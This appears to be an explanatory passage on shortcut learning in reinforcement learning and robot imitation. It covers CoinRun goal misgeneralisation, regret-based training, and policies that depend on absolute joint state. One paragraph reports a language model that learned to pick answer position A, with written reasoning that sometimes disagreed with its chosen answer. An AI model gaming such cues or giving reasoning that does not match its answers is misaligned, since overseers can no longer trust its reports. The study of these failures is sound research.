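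CoinRun is one of the Procgen games. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to measure how well agents perform on levels they have never played. The character starts at the far left, avoids obstacles and enemies, and collects a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. The training levels varied in many respects, but the coin was always at the end, so agents could succeed by learning either to get the coin or to run to the end.

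An agent that runs to the end will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the share of coins collected can be misleading. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with a baseline of 55.50% for collecting it in passing. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison using an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin somewhat less often than the invisible one, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

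### A shortcut that survives a centred view

Centring the view on the agent can't prevent this failure, because CoinRun already does that. Trumpp and colleagues list it among the games whose view stays centred on the agent both horizontally and vertically, and *ARROW* (2026) treats a camera that does not follow the agent as a variation on the ordinary game. "Run right" is relative to the agent's current position, so it needs no absolute coordinates. It works in training for the same reason that "go left" worked in Simple Zelda.

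Mirroring half the levels would stop "run right" from working, but "run to the wall at the end" would still work every time. Langosco and colleagues found evidence that the agent had learned versions of both rules, in two different outputs of its network. The output that estimated future reward was highest near the end wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to it. The output that chose actions followed "run right". When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

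The same researchers also trained agents in a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agents still went to the corner. This shortcut could rely on absolute coordinates, since Procgen's maze stays still in the picture while the mouse moves. In CoinRun, relative coordinates leave the shortcut intact, though neither game shows that they are useless.

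Some of the failures did not involve location. Agents trained to reach a yellow line in a maze later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and they chose the gem 89% of the time. In training, the goal was always both yellow and a line, so the rewards didn't indicate whether colour or shape mattered, and no choice of coordinates would resolve that ambiguity.

### Failing with skill

Langosco and colleagues call these failures goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. An agent that got stuck at the first obstacle would also miss the coin, but because it had lost the skill to get past obstacles.

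Their formal definition compares two explanations of a path τ that an agent takes. Under one, the agent is trying to reach some goal. Under the other, it follows fixed responses to what is in front of it, with no goal. Averaging over many possible goals and many possible sets of responses gives two probabilities, and goal misgeneralisation requires

low reward in the new setting, and P(τ | some goal) > P(τ | fixed responses)

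The researchers tested the definition on a small grid. A path to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.067 for random wandering by an agent that had memorised one route. They constructed these paths by rule rather than taking them from trained agents, so the test shows only that the definition can separate clear cases. The calculation is impractical for a game as complex as CoinRun.

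### Moving the coin in a few levels

The simplest remedy is to vary the coin's position during training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents became much better at going for it in the test, and randomizing a larger share of levels helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere in a level.

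In the earlier deer example, the best rule changed only after many exceptions, because the animal's shape was itself unreliable. The coin always gives the reward, so even one level with a moved coin makes "get the coin" the better rule. However, training may not find a rule that is only slightly better.

Varying a small share of training levels often isn't enough to prevent a shortcut, and the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule. In the maze, Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the corner region where the cheese could appear, and the agents kept using location until the region was quite large. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built a similar maze and varied the share of levels with the cheese away from the corner. Agents trained in the ordinary way went to the wrong place until that share reached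 about 10%. In a second maze, where the cheese usually sat on a dish and the agent could learn to seek the dish instead, 1% was enough.

### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Rare exceptions have little effect on training because they barely change the average score. Suppose reaching the cheese earns 1 point and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes. An agent that always runs to the corner averages about 0.99 points, compared with 1 for a perfect agent. Training that stops within 0.01 points of the best score can therefore leave the shortcut in place.

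Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore trained agents to reduce their regret:

regret = best possible score on a level − the agent's score on that level

The corner-running agent has an average regret of only 0.01, but its regret is 1 on a maze with the cheese elsewhere. Minimax regret training aims to minimize an agent's regret on whichever mix of levels is worst for it. The researchers proved that an agent within ε of the best result on this measure is also within ε of the best score on any mix of the available levels. The corner-running agent can't meet that standard because it fails on mixes of mazes with the cheese elsewhere.

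In practice, a program can't check every level. One method stores levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and trains on them repeatedly. Another also edits the stored levels slightly to create similar ones. In the corner maze, every version worked when 1% of levels had the cheese elsewhere, and some worked with fewer.

Estimating regret is difficult because the best possible score is usually unknown. The standard estimate uses the best score the agent has ever achieved on that level. This failed in a game where the agent collects keys to open chests and can learn to collect more keys than it needs. The agent rarely scored well on the levels that exposed this mistake, so the estimate of its regret there was too low. With this estimate, the method that edits levels did worse than ordinary training. When the researchers calculated the true best score instead, the same method worked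 in all three games, even when only 0.001% of the original levels distinguished the two goals.

If the goals lead to the same behavior in every training level, a program that only replays levels has no useful level to select. A program that edits levels can still help if it can move the cheese, and in one version of the experiment it did. Both approaches depend on creating the missing situation and rewarding the agent correctly in it. That is easy in a game, but a hospital can't change which patients it receives in the same way.

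### Later work on the same failure

Agents may also train in stages with different goals. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents trained to seek one object and then another, and examines how well their training history predicts what they will pursue in a new environment.

A model can also learn a position in a list. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a language model trained on multiple-choice questions where the right answer was always option A. Every training answer was correct, but the model learned to choose the position. Even when its written reasoning led to the right answer, the model did not always select it. Shuffling the options during training would remove the cue, as moving the coin did in CoinRun.

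## Robot arms: absolute joint positions against relative movements

Robot arms learn from demonstrations more often than from rewards, the method used for the game agents in the previous section. A person steers the arm by remote control while software records what happens, and a network, called a policy, then learns to reproduce the person's movements. The policy's inputs usually include camera images and the robot's state, meaning the angles of its joints or the position, tilt and opening of its gripper.

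Only the cameras show where the objects are. But if the objects stay in the same places in every demonstration, the policy can predict the next movement from the state alone, so it can learn to replay the demonstrated path and make little use of the images.

### A table at a different height

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, tested this with π0, a policy that other developers had already trained on a large amount of robot data. They trained it further on demonstrations of picking up a pen and putting it in a holder, always on a table 80 cm high. The policy's outputs were movements relative to the gripper's current position, so only its inputs contained absolute coordinates. The table shows successes out of 30 attempts at each height:

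| Input | 80 cm | 72 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras and state | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Cameras and state, with the state shifted by hand | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Cameras and state, with random noise in the height | 30 | 24 | 11 |
| Cameras only | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Cameras only, with wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

In the demonstrations, the gripper closed on the pen at a height of about 80 cm. A policy that relied only on the state would stop the gripper 8 cm above the lower table and drive it toward a point 10 cm below the surface of the higher one.

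The second row is the best evidence that the state caused the failures. The researchers shifted the height reading to match the new table, so the policy received roughly the numbers it would have received at 80 cm. With nothing else changed, the policy succeeded every time. The shift in effect measured height from the tabletop instead of from a fixed origin, which required knowing the table's height.

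Making the height reading less reliable by adding up to 5 cm of random noise helped more on the lower table than on the higher one. The lower table was slightly closer to the training height, but the higher one may also have been harder for other reasons, since the policy without state did worse there too.

A policy without state has to get all its information from the images. The target was sometimes outside the ordinary wrist camera's view of 87 by 58 degrees. Using two cameras with views of 120 by 120 degrees, one above the gripper and one below, raised success on the higher table from 17 to 29. A policy that received the state failed every time at both new heights, even with the better cameras.

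All five versions were perfect at 80 cm, the training height, so testing there could not have distinguished them. This is another case of underspecification, like the two rules for phones on a road.

Including the state also hurt performance when objects moved sideways. With the pen holder 5 or 10 cm from its usual place, the policy with state never succeeded, while the policy with wide-angle cameras and no state succeeded 58% of the time. Removing the state raised success at folding a shirt from 18% to 83% when one or both arms had moved 15 cm, and success at fetching a bottle from a refrigerator from 12% to 78% when the refrigerator had moved. Two other kinds of network showed the same pattern on the pen task.

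### Why joint angles don't carry over

Removing the state worked only when the policy also predicted relative gripper movements. Zhao and colleagues tried four kinds of output without state input, using the wide-angle cameras. All four succeeded every time at the training position, but only one worked elsewhere:

| Output | New heights | New horizontal positions |
|---|---|---|
| Relative gripper movement | 98% | 58% |
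| Absolute gripper position | 0% | 0% |
| Relative joint angles | 0% | 0% |
| Absolute joint angles | 0% | 0% |

The failure of relative joint angles is less obvious than that of the absolute outputs. Suppose the gripper is 10 cm above the pen, and the wrist camera's image is the same whether the table is at 80 or 90 cm. A policy that uses only this image will give the same output at both heights. If the output is a gripper movement Δp, the new position is

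p_new = p + Δp

where p is the current position. An instruction to move 10 cm down therefore works at either height. If the output is a change in joint angles Δθ, the movement is

Δp = f(Δθ, θ)

where θ is the list of current joint angles and f depends on the arm's geometry. The same Δθ produces a different movement because θ differs between the two heights.

A simplified arm with two 50 cm segments shows the size of the effect. Its shoulder is level with a tabletop 80 cm high, and its gripper is 60 cm in front of the shoulder. To lower the gripper 10 cm straight down to the tabletop, the shoulder rotates 8.9° downward and the elbow bends 1.2°. On a 90 cm table, with the shoulder at the same height as before, the same descent takes 7.2° at the shoulder and 3.5° at the elbow. If the policy repeats the rotations it learned at 80 cm, the gripper moves 10.3 cm down and 1.7 cm forward, which is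 enough to miss a pen.

Giving the policy the current joint angles would, in principle, let it compute the right rotations. But it would also restore the cue the researchers removed, and demonstrations at a single height contain no examples of how the rotations should change with height.

### A fixed camera gives the position away

The argument for relative gripper movements depends on the images staying the same when the table moves. This is roughly true for a wrist camera, which moves with the gripper, but not for a fixed overhead camera. A higher table looks larger from above, so a model can infer the table's height from the overhead image even without the state.

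Zhao and colleagues therefore removed the overhead camera as well and tried larger changes. Without it, success rose from 0% to 100% on a table 100 cm high, from 0% to 80% when the pen holder was 20 cm from its usual place, and from 47% to 87% when the holder was twice as high. The policy may have used the overhead image as another shortcut, or it may have handled unfamiliar images badly. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations.

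Removing this camera is safe only if the wrist cameras show everything the task requires, as they did here. Removing it also leaves some cues to the location. The researchers report that moving the robot and table to a new background may require further training.

### Three encodings of a position on a rail

A robot can also keep its state but measure it from a different origin. In *When Absolute State Fails* (2026), Alvarez, Watanabe and colleagues compared three encodings of this state on a robot that slides along rails behind the shelves of a convenience store. Its task is to pick up a fallen bottle and stand it upright. The training data contained 2,500 demonstrations from many starting positions, about 70 hours in all.

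Let s_t be the robot's position on the rails at time t, s_0 its position when the attempt began, and a_(t+k) the target position k steps later. The policy predicts a whole chunk of such targets at once. The encodings are:

- **Absolute:** the state is s_t and the action is a_(t+k).
- **Relative to the start:** the state is s_t − s_0 and the action is a_(t+k) − s_0.
- **No state:** the policy receives no rail position, and the action is a_(t+k) − s_t.

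Suppose the robot started at 200 cm on one rail, is now at 210 cm and should move to 212 cm. The absolute encoding gives a state of 210 and an action of 212. The encoding relative to the start gives a state of 10 and an action of 12. The encoding with no state gives only an action of 2, the movement from the current position.

The second encoding discards the robot's starting position but keeps how far it has moved since then. The third discards both. All three keep the arm's other joints in absolute values, because these don't depend on where the robot stands along the rails.

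| Encoding | Success, familiar positions | Success, new positions | Average score, familiar | Average score, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 5% | 0% | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Relative to the start | 50% | 25% | 3.30 | 2.94 |
| No state | 20% | 20% | 2.25 | 2.56 |

A policy scores one point each for grasping the bottle, turning it upright, setting its base on the shelf and letting go without the bottle falling over. The policy without state did no worse at new positions than at familiar ones. The start-relative policy did somewhat worse at new positions, but its average score was still higher than the other policy's at both new and familiar positions.

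These percentages come from only about 36 trials per encoding. The 5% for the absolute encoding was a single success, and the gap between 25% and 20% at new positions is about one trial. The absolute policy got 0% at new positions because it moved so dangerously that the researchers halted the trials and scored them all as zero. The trials at new positions also used unfamiliar types of bottle, so position alone may not explain the start-relative policy's drop.

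A shortcut probably doesn't explain why the absolute policy scored only 5% at familiar positions, because a shortcut should have worked there. Alvarez and colleagues suggest that measuring movements from the starting position makes learning more efficient. Demonstrations from different shelves become nearly the same movements, so each one helps the policy everywhere. With absolute values, the policy has to learn what to do at many separate positions, with few examples of each.

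The start of an attempt is a convenient reference point because the robot can record it exactly, but it is useful only if the robot starts in a similar place relative to the bottle each time. The researchers also warn that the method may not suit rotating joints. The effect of a 10° rotation depends on the arm's current pose, whereas moving ten centimetres along a rail is the same movement anywhere on it.

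### Precision and transfer

In the bottle experiment, the policy without state was the less precise of the two relative versions. Alvarez and colleagues report that its movements drifted, especially in the stages that needed accuracy. How much a relative policy drifts depends partly on how it defines each movement.

Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies*, compared ways of defining movements in more than 13,000 trials on real robots. Within a chunk, a policy can measure each target from the previous predicted one or measure all of them from the robot's position when the chunk began. With the first method, errors add up, as they did with pedestrian offsets. If the total size of the prediction errors is at most δ, the worst case for a chunk of k steps is about

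previous target as origin: (2k + 1)δ / π

start of the chunk as origin: δ

For 60 steps, or two seconds of movement, the first bound is almost 39 times the second. Real errors partly cancel out, so the typical difference should be smaller. In the trials, measuring from the start of the chunk scored about 10% higher on average.

With that method, relative movements did better than absolute ones by 8–15 points on average, for both kinds of network and for both joint and gripper coordinates. The test objects were spread over the same grid of positions as in training, so transfer to new places can't explain the gain. Relative movements seem easier to learn even where absolute ones should work.

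Joint coordinates generally did better than gripper coordinates on a single robot with plenty of data. Gripper coordinates did better when the researchers trained across two kinds of robot or started from a pretrained policy. Software has to convert a gripper command into joint angles, which can introduce errors. But "move 10 cm down" means the same thing on two differently built arms, while a list of joint angles does not. This fits the pen task, where joint movements worked perfectly at 80 cm and failed at other heights.

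The direction of a movement also depends on the frame it is measured in, which can be the room's, the robot's or the gripper's own. *Towards Human-level Intelligence via Human-like Whole-Body Manipulation*, a 2025 report, compared all three and found that the gripper's frame worked best across several tasks. This frame turns with the gripper, so the movement stays aligned with a wrist camera's image. For a robot with two hands, *Pixel* (2026) instead measures the movements of both hands and the head from one shared frame, which it resets at the start of each chunk.

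### When the state crowds out the cameras

Adding the state can make a policy worse even when the robot stays in one place. *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared policies trained with and without state on tasks where the objects' positions varied but the gripper always started from the same point. Adding the state lowered success on all eight simulated tasks and all six real ones.

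To find out when giving a policy the robot's state hurt performance, the researchers had the camera-only policy carry out an assembly task but, for ten steps, switched to the policy that also received the state. The switch made little difference while the arm was continuing a movement. It noticeably lowered success when the movement had to change, such as when the arm had to find the base on which to place a part. The policy needed the cameras at those moments because the state contains no information about the object.

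The researchers trace this to training. When a gripper closes, only a few pixels change, but the number for how far it is open changes clearly. The network can reduce its errors fastest by using that number, so the part that processes images gets little correction, much as in the earlier proof by LaBonte and Muthukumar.

Their remedy slows down learning from the state at the moments when vision matters. A separate network estimates the probability ρ that the robot's movement is changing, and training multiplies each update to the state-processing part by λ(1 − ρ), where λ is a constant. When a change of movement is certain, that part learns nothing from the example. The table shows success, in percent, with objects outside the range of positions in the training data:

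| Task | Cameras only | Cameras and state | Cameras and state, adjusted training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 78 | 62 | 88 |
| Picking from a bin | 59 | 32 | 67 |
| Stacking | 63 | 49 | 72 |
| Threading | 32 | 28 | 49 |

With the adjustment, the policy with state did better than the camera-only policy on every task in the table. So the state was useful, and the problem was how the policy learned to use it in ordinary training. The adjustment also helped Octo, a pretrained robot policy, on four tasks at familiar positions.

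### Evidence for keeping the state

Two other studies show how a policy can perform worse without the robot's state as input. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a successor to π0 in simulated kitchens. On 45 simple tasks, the model succeeded 54.6% of the time without state and 55.7–57.7% with it, depending on how the state entered the network. Only the largest gain was statistically distinguishable from zero.

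A short history of the state helped more on tasks with two or three stages. Success rose from 28.2% with the current reading alone to 39.0% with the last eight. Repeating the current reading eight times gave only 30.8%, so the benefit came from how the state had changed, not from the extra inputs. Much longer histories made the policies worse. The choice between joint angles and gripper positions for the state made little difference.

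These tests used new attempts at tasks from the training data, in kitchens where the robot's starting position varied. They don't show how the policies would perform with an unfamiliar table height. The varied starting positions made absolute position a poor guide to where the objects were, which may explain why the state did no overall harm here.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a far larger loss in *Let It Be Simple* when they removed the state from a small policy and tested it on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four groups of tasks. Its success rate fell from 96.4% to 33.8% in one group and from 85.2% to 2.0% in the group with the longest tasks. On the same benchmark, the pretrained π0 had averaged 93.8% with state and 94.5% without it. The models' differences in size and prior training may explain the contrast, but neither study tested this.

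The small policy without state still predicted the movements in recorded demonstrations as accurately as the full one, but it failed when it had to act on the results of its own movements. The researchers restarted some of its failed attempts from just before the grasp and let each policy continue. The policy without state completed 6% of them. The policy with state completed 94%, so most of the situations were recoverable.

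### Penalising position in the features

An earlier method kept all the inputs but discouraged the network from using absolute position. Yin, Gao and Chen (2022) proposed it in *Spatial Generalization of Visual Imitation Learning with Position-Invariant Regularization* after observing that policies trained on images tend to memorise where objects are. The distance and direction from the robot to the object would be a better guide.

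Their method finds the parts of the image that most affect the policy's decision and picks a point from them. It then uses adversarial training to remove information about that point from the policy's internal features. A second network receives these features along with either that point or a point from another image, and training penalises the policy when the network correctly identifies which point it received. Adversarial training had little effect on camera traps, where it was used to hide the identity of the camera.

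In a simulated task of pushing an object into a marked area, the method raised success from 9% with ordinary training to 63%. The best alternative, randomly cropping the images, reached 42%. On a real arm, the method succeeded in 11 of 20 attempts, compared with 7 of 20 for a standard technique for preventing overfitting. That difference could easily be due to chance, although the gap was wider when distracting objects were present.

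Even with the penalty, Yin and colleagues still needed varied demonstrations. They placed the robot and objects at random in each simulated demonstration because they found a fixed arrangement too restrictive for the model to learn to handle new ones. Success also fell when they used fewer demonstrations.

### More varied demonstrations

Zhao and colleagues also tried to stop a policy from relying on one table height by collecting 30 demonstrations at each centimetre from 75 to 84 cm, while keeping the state as an input. Its success rate at 72 and 90 cm was only 12%, compared with 98% for the policy without state.

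This was a hard test for varied data, because both test heights lay outside the range of the demonstrations. A policy might learn a separate height for each table it has seen, like the rule in the road example that listed the positions of homes. Training on ten neighbouring heights was not enough for a table 3 or 6 cm beyond them. The result doesn't show how the policy would have done with demonstrations from 70 to 95 cm, and collecting those would take more work than removing an input.

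How factors vary together in the demonstrations can matter more than the number of demonstrations. *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation* (Jung and Park, 2026) studied a humanoid robot that was supposed to pick up an apple with the nearer hand. Some policies chose the wrong hand when the arms started in a particular pose. Exchanging the values of two right-arm joints between two starting poses switched the behaviour, so the choice of hand depended partly on how the robot's right arm was bent.

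An earlier training set of 306 demonstrations used only two starting poses and linked each to the apple's position, so a policy could infer where the apple was from the pose. The researchers replaced that set with 304 demonstrations from eight poses, each with the apple equally often on the left and on the right. The policies became much more robust with almost the same amount of data. Adding demonstrations near one weak pose raised success there from 30% to 75%. Removing the robot's state from the policy's input might not have been enough in this case, because the cameras can see the robot's arms.

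Large collections of robot data can contain the same kind of link. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recordings from many laboratories. Each contribution covers few scenes and camera angles, and the contributions overlap little. A policy can therefore recognise which contribution an image came from and carry out a task from that contribution, whatever the instruction. In one test, three policies were told to put a spoon on a towel, but all of them reached for a can of cola, a task that appeared only in a different part of the data.

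The researchers measured the link with a score from 0 to 1. For two sources with no tasks or viewpoints in common, it is

4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety of tasks and viewpoints within each source, in bits. If each source has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the score is 1. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints in each, C is 8 and the score falls to 1/3. But the viewpoint still reveals the source perfectly, and so still rules out half the tasks. Only overlap between the sources can change that.

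Overlap helped in a test on a real arm. Xing and colleagues trained π0 on one object filmed from one viewpoint and another object filmed from a second viewpoint. When they swapped the viewpoints, the policy often chose the object paired with that viewpoint in training, and it succeeded only 20% of the time. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, raised success on the swapped pairs to 75%, and the policy no longer chose objects by viewpoint. When they instead used software to generate each scene from the other viewpoint, success rose to 55% without new demonstrations.

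Extra variety hurt performance when it was correlated with the task. In simulation, the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. Success on new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero because each viewpoint now identified a single task.
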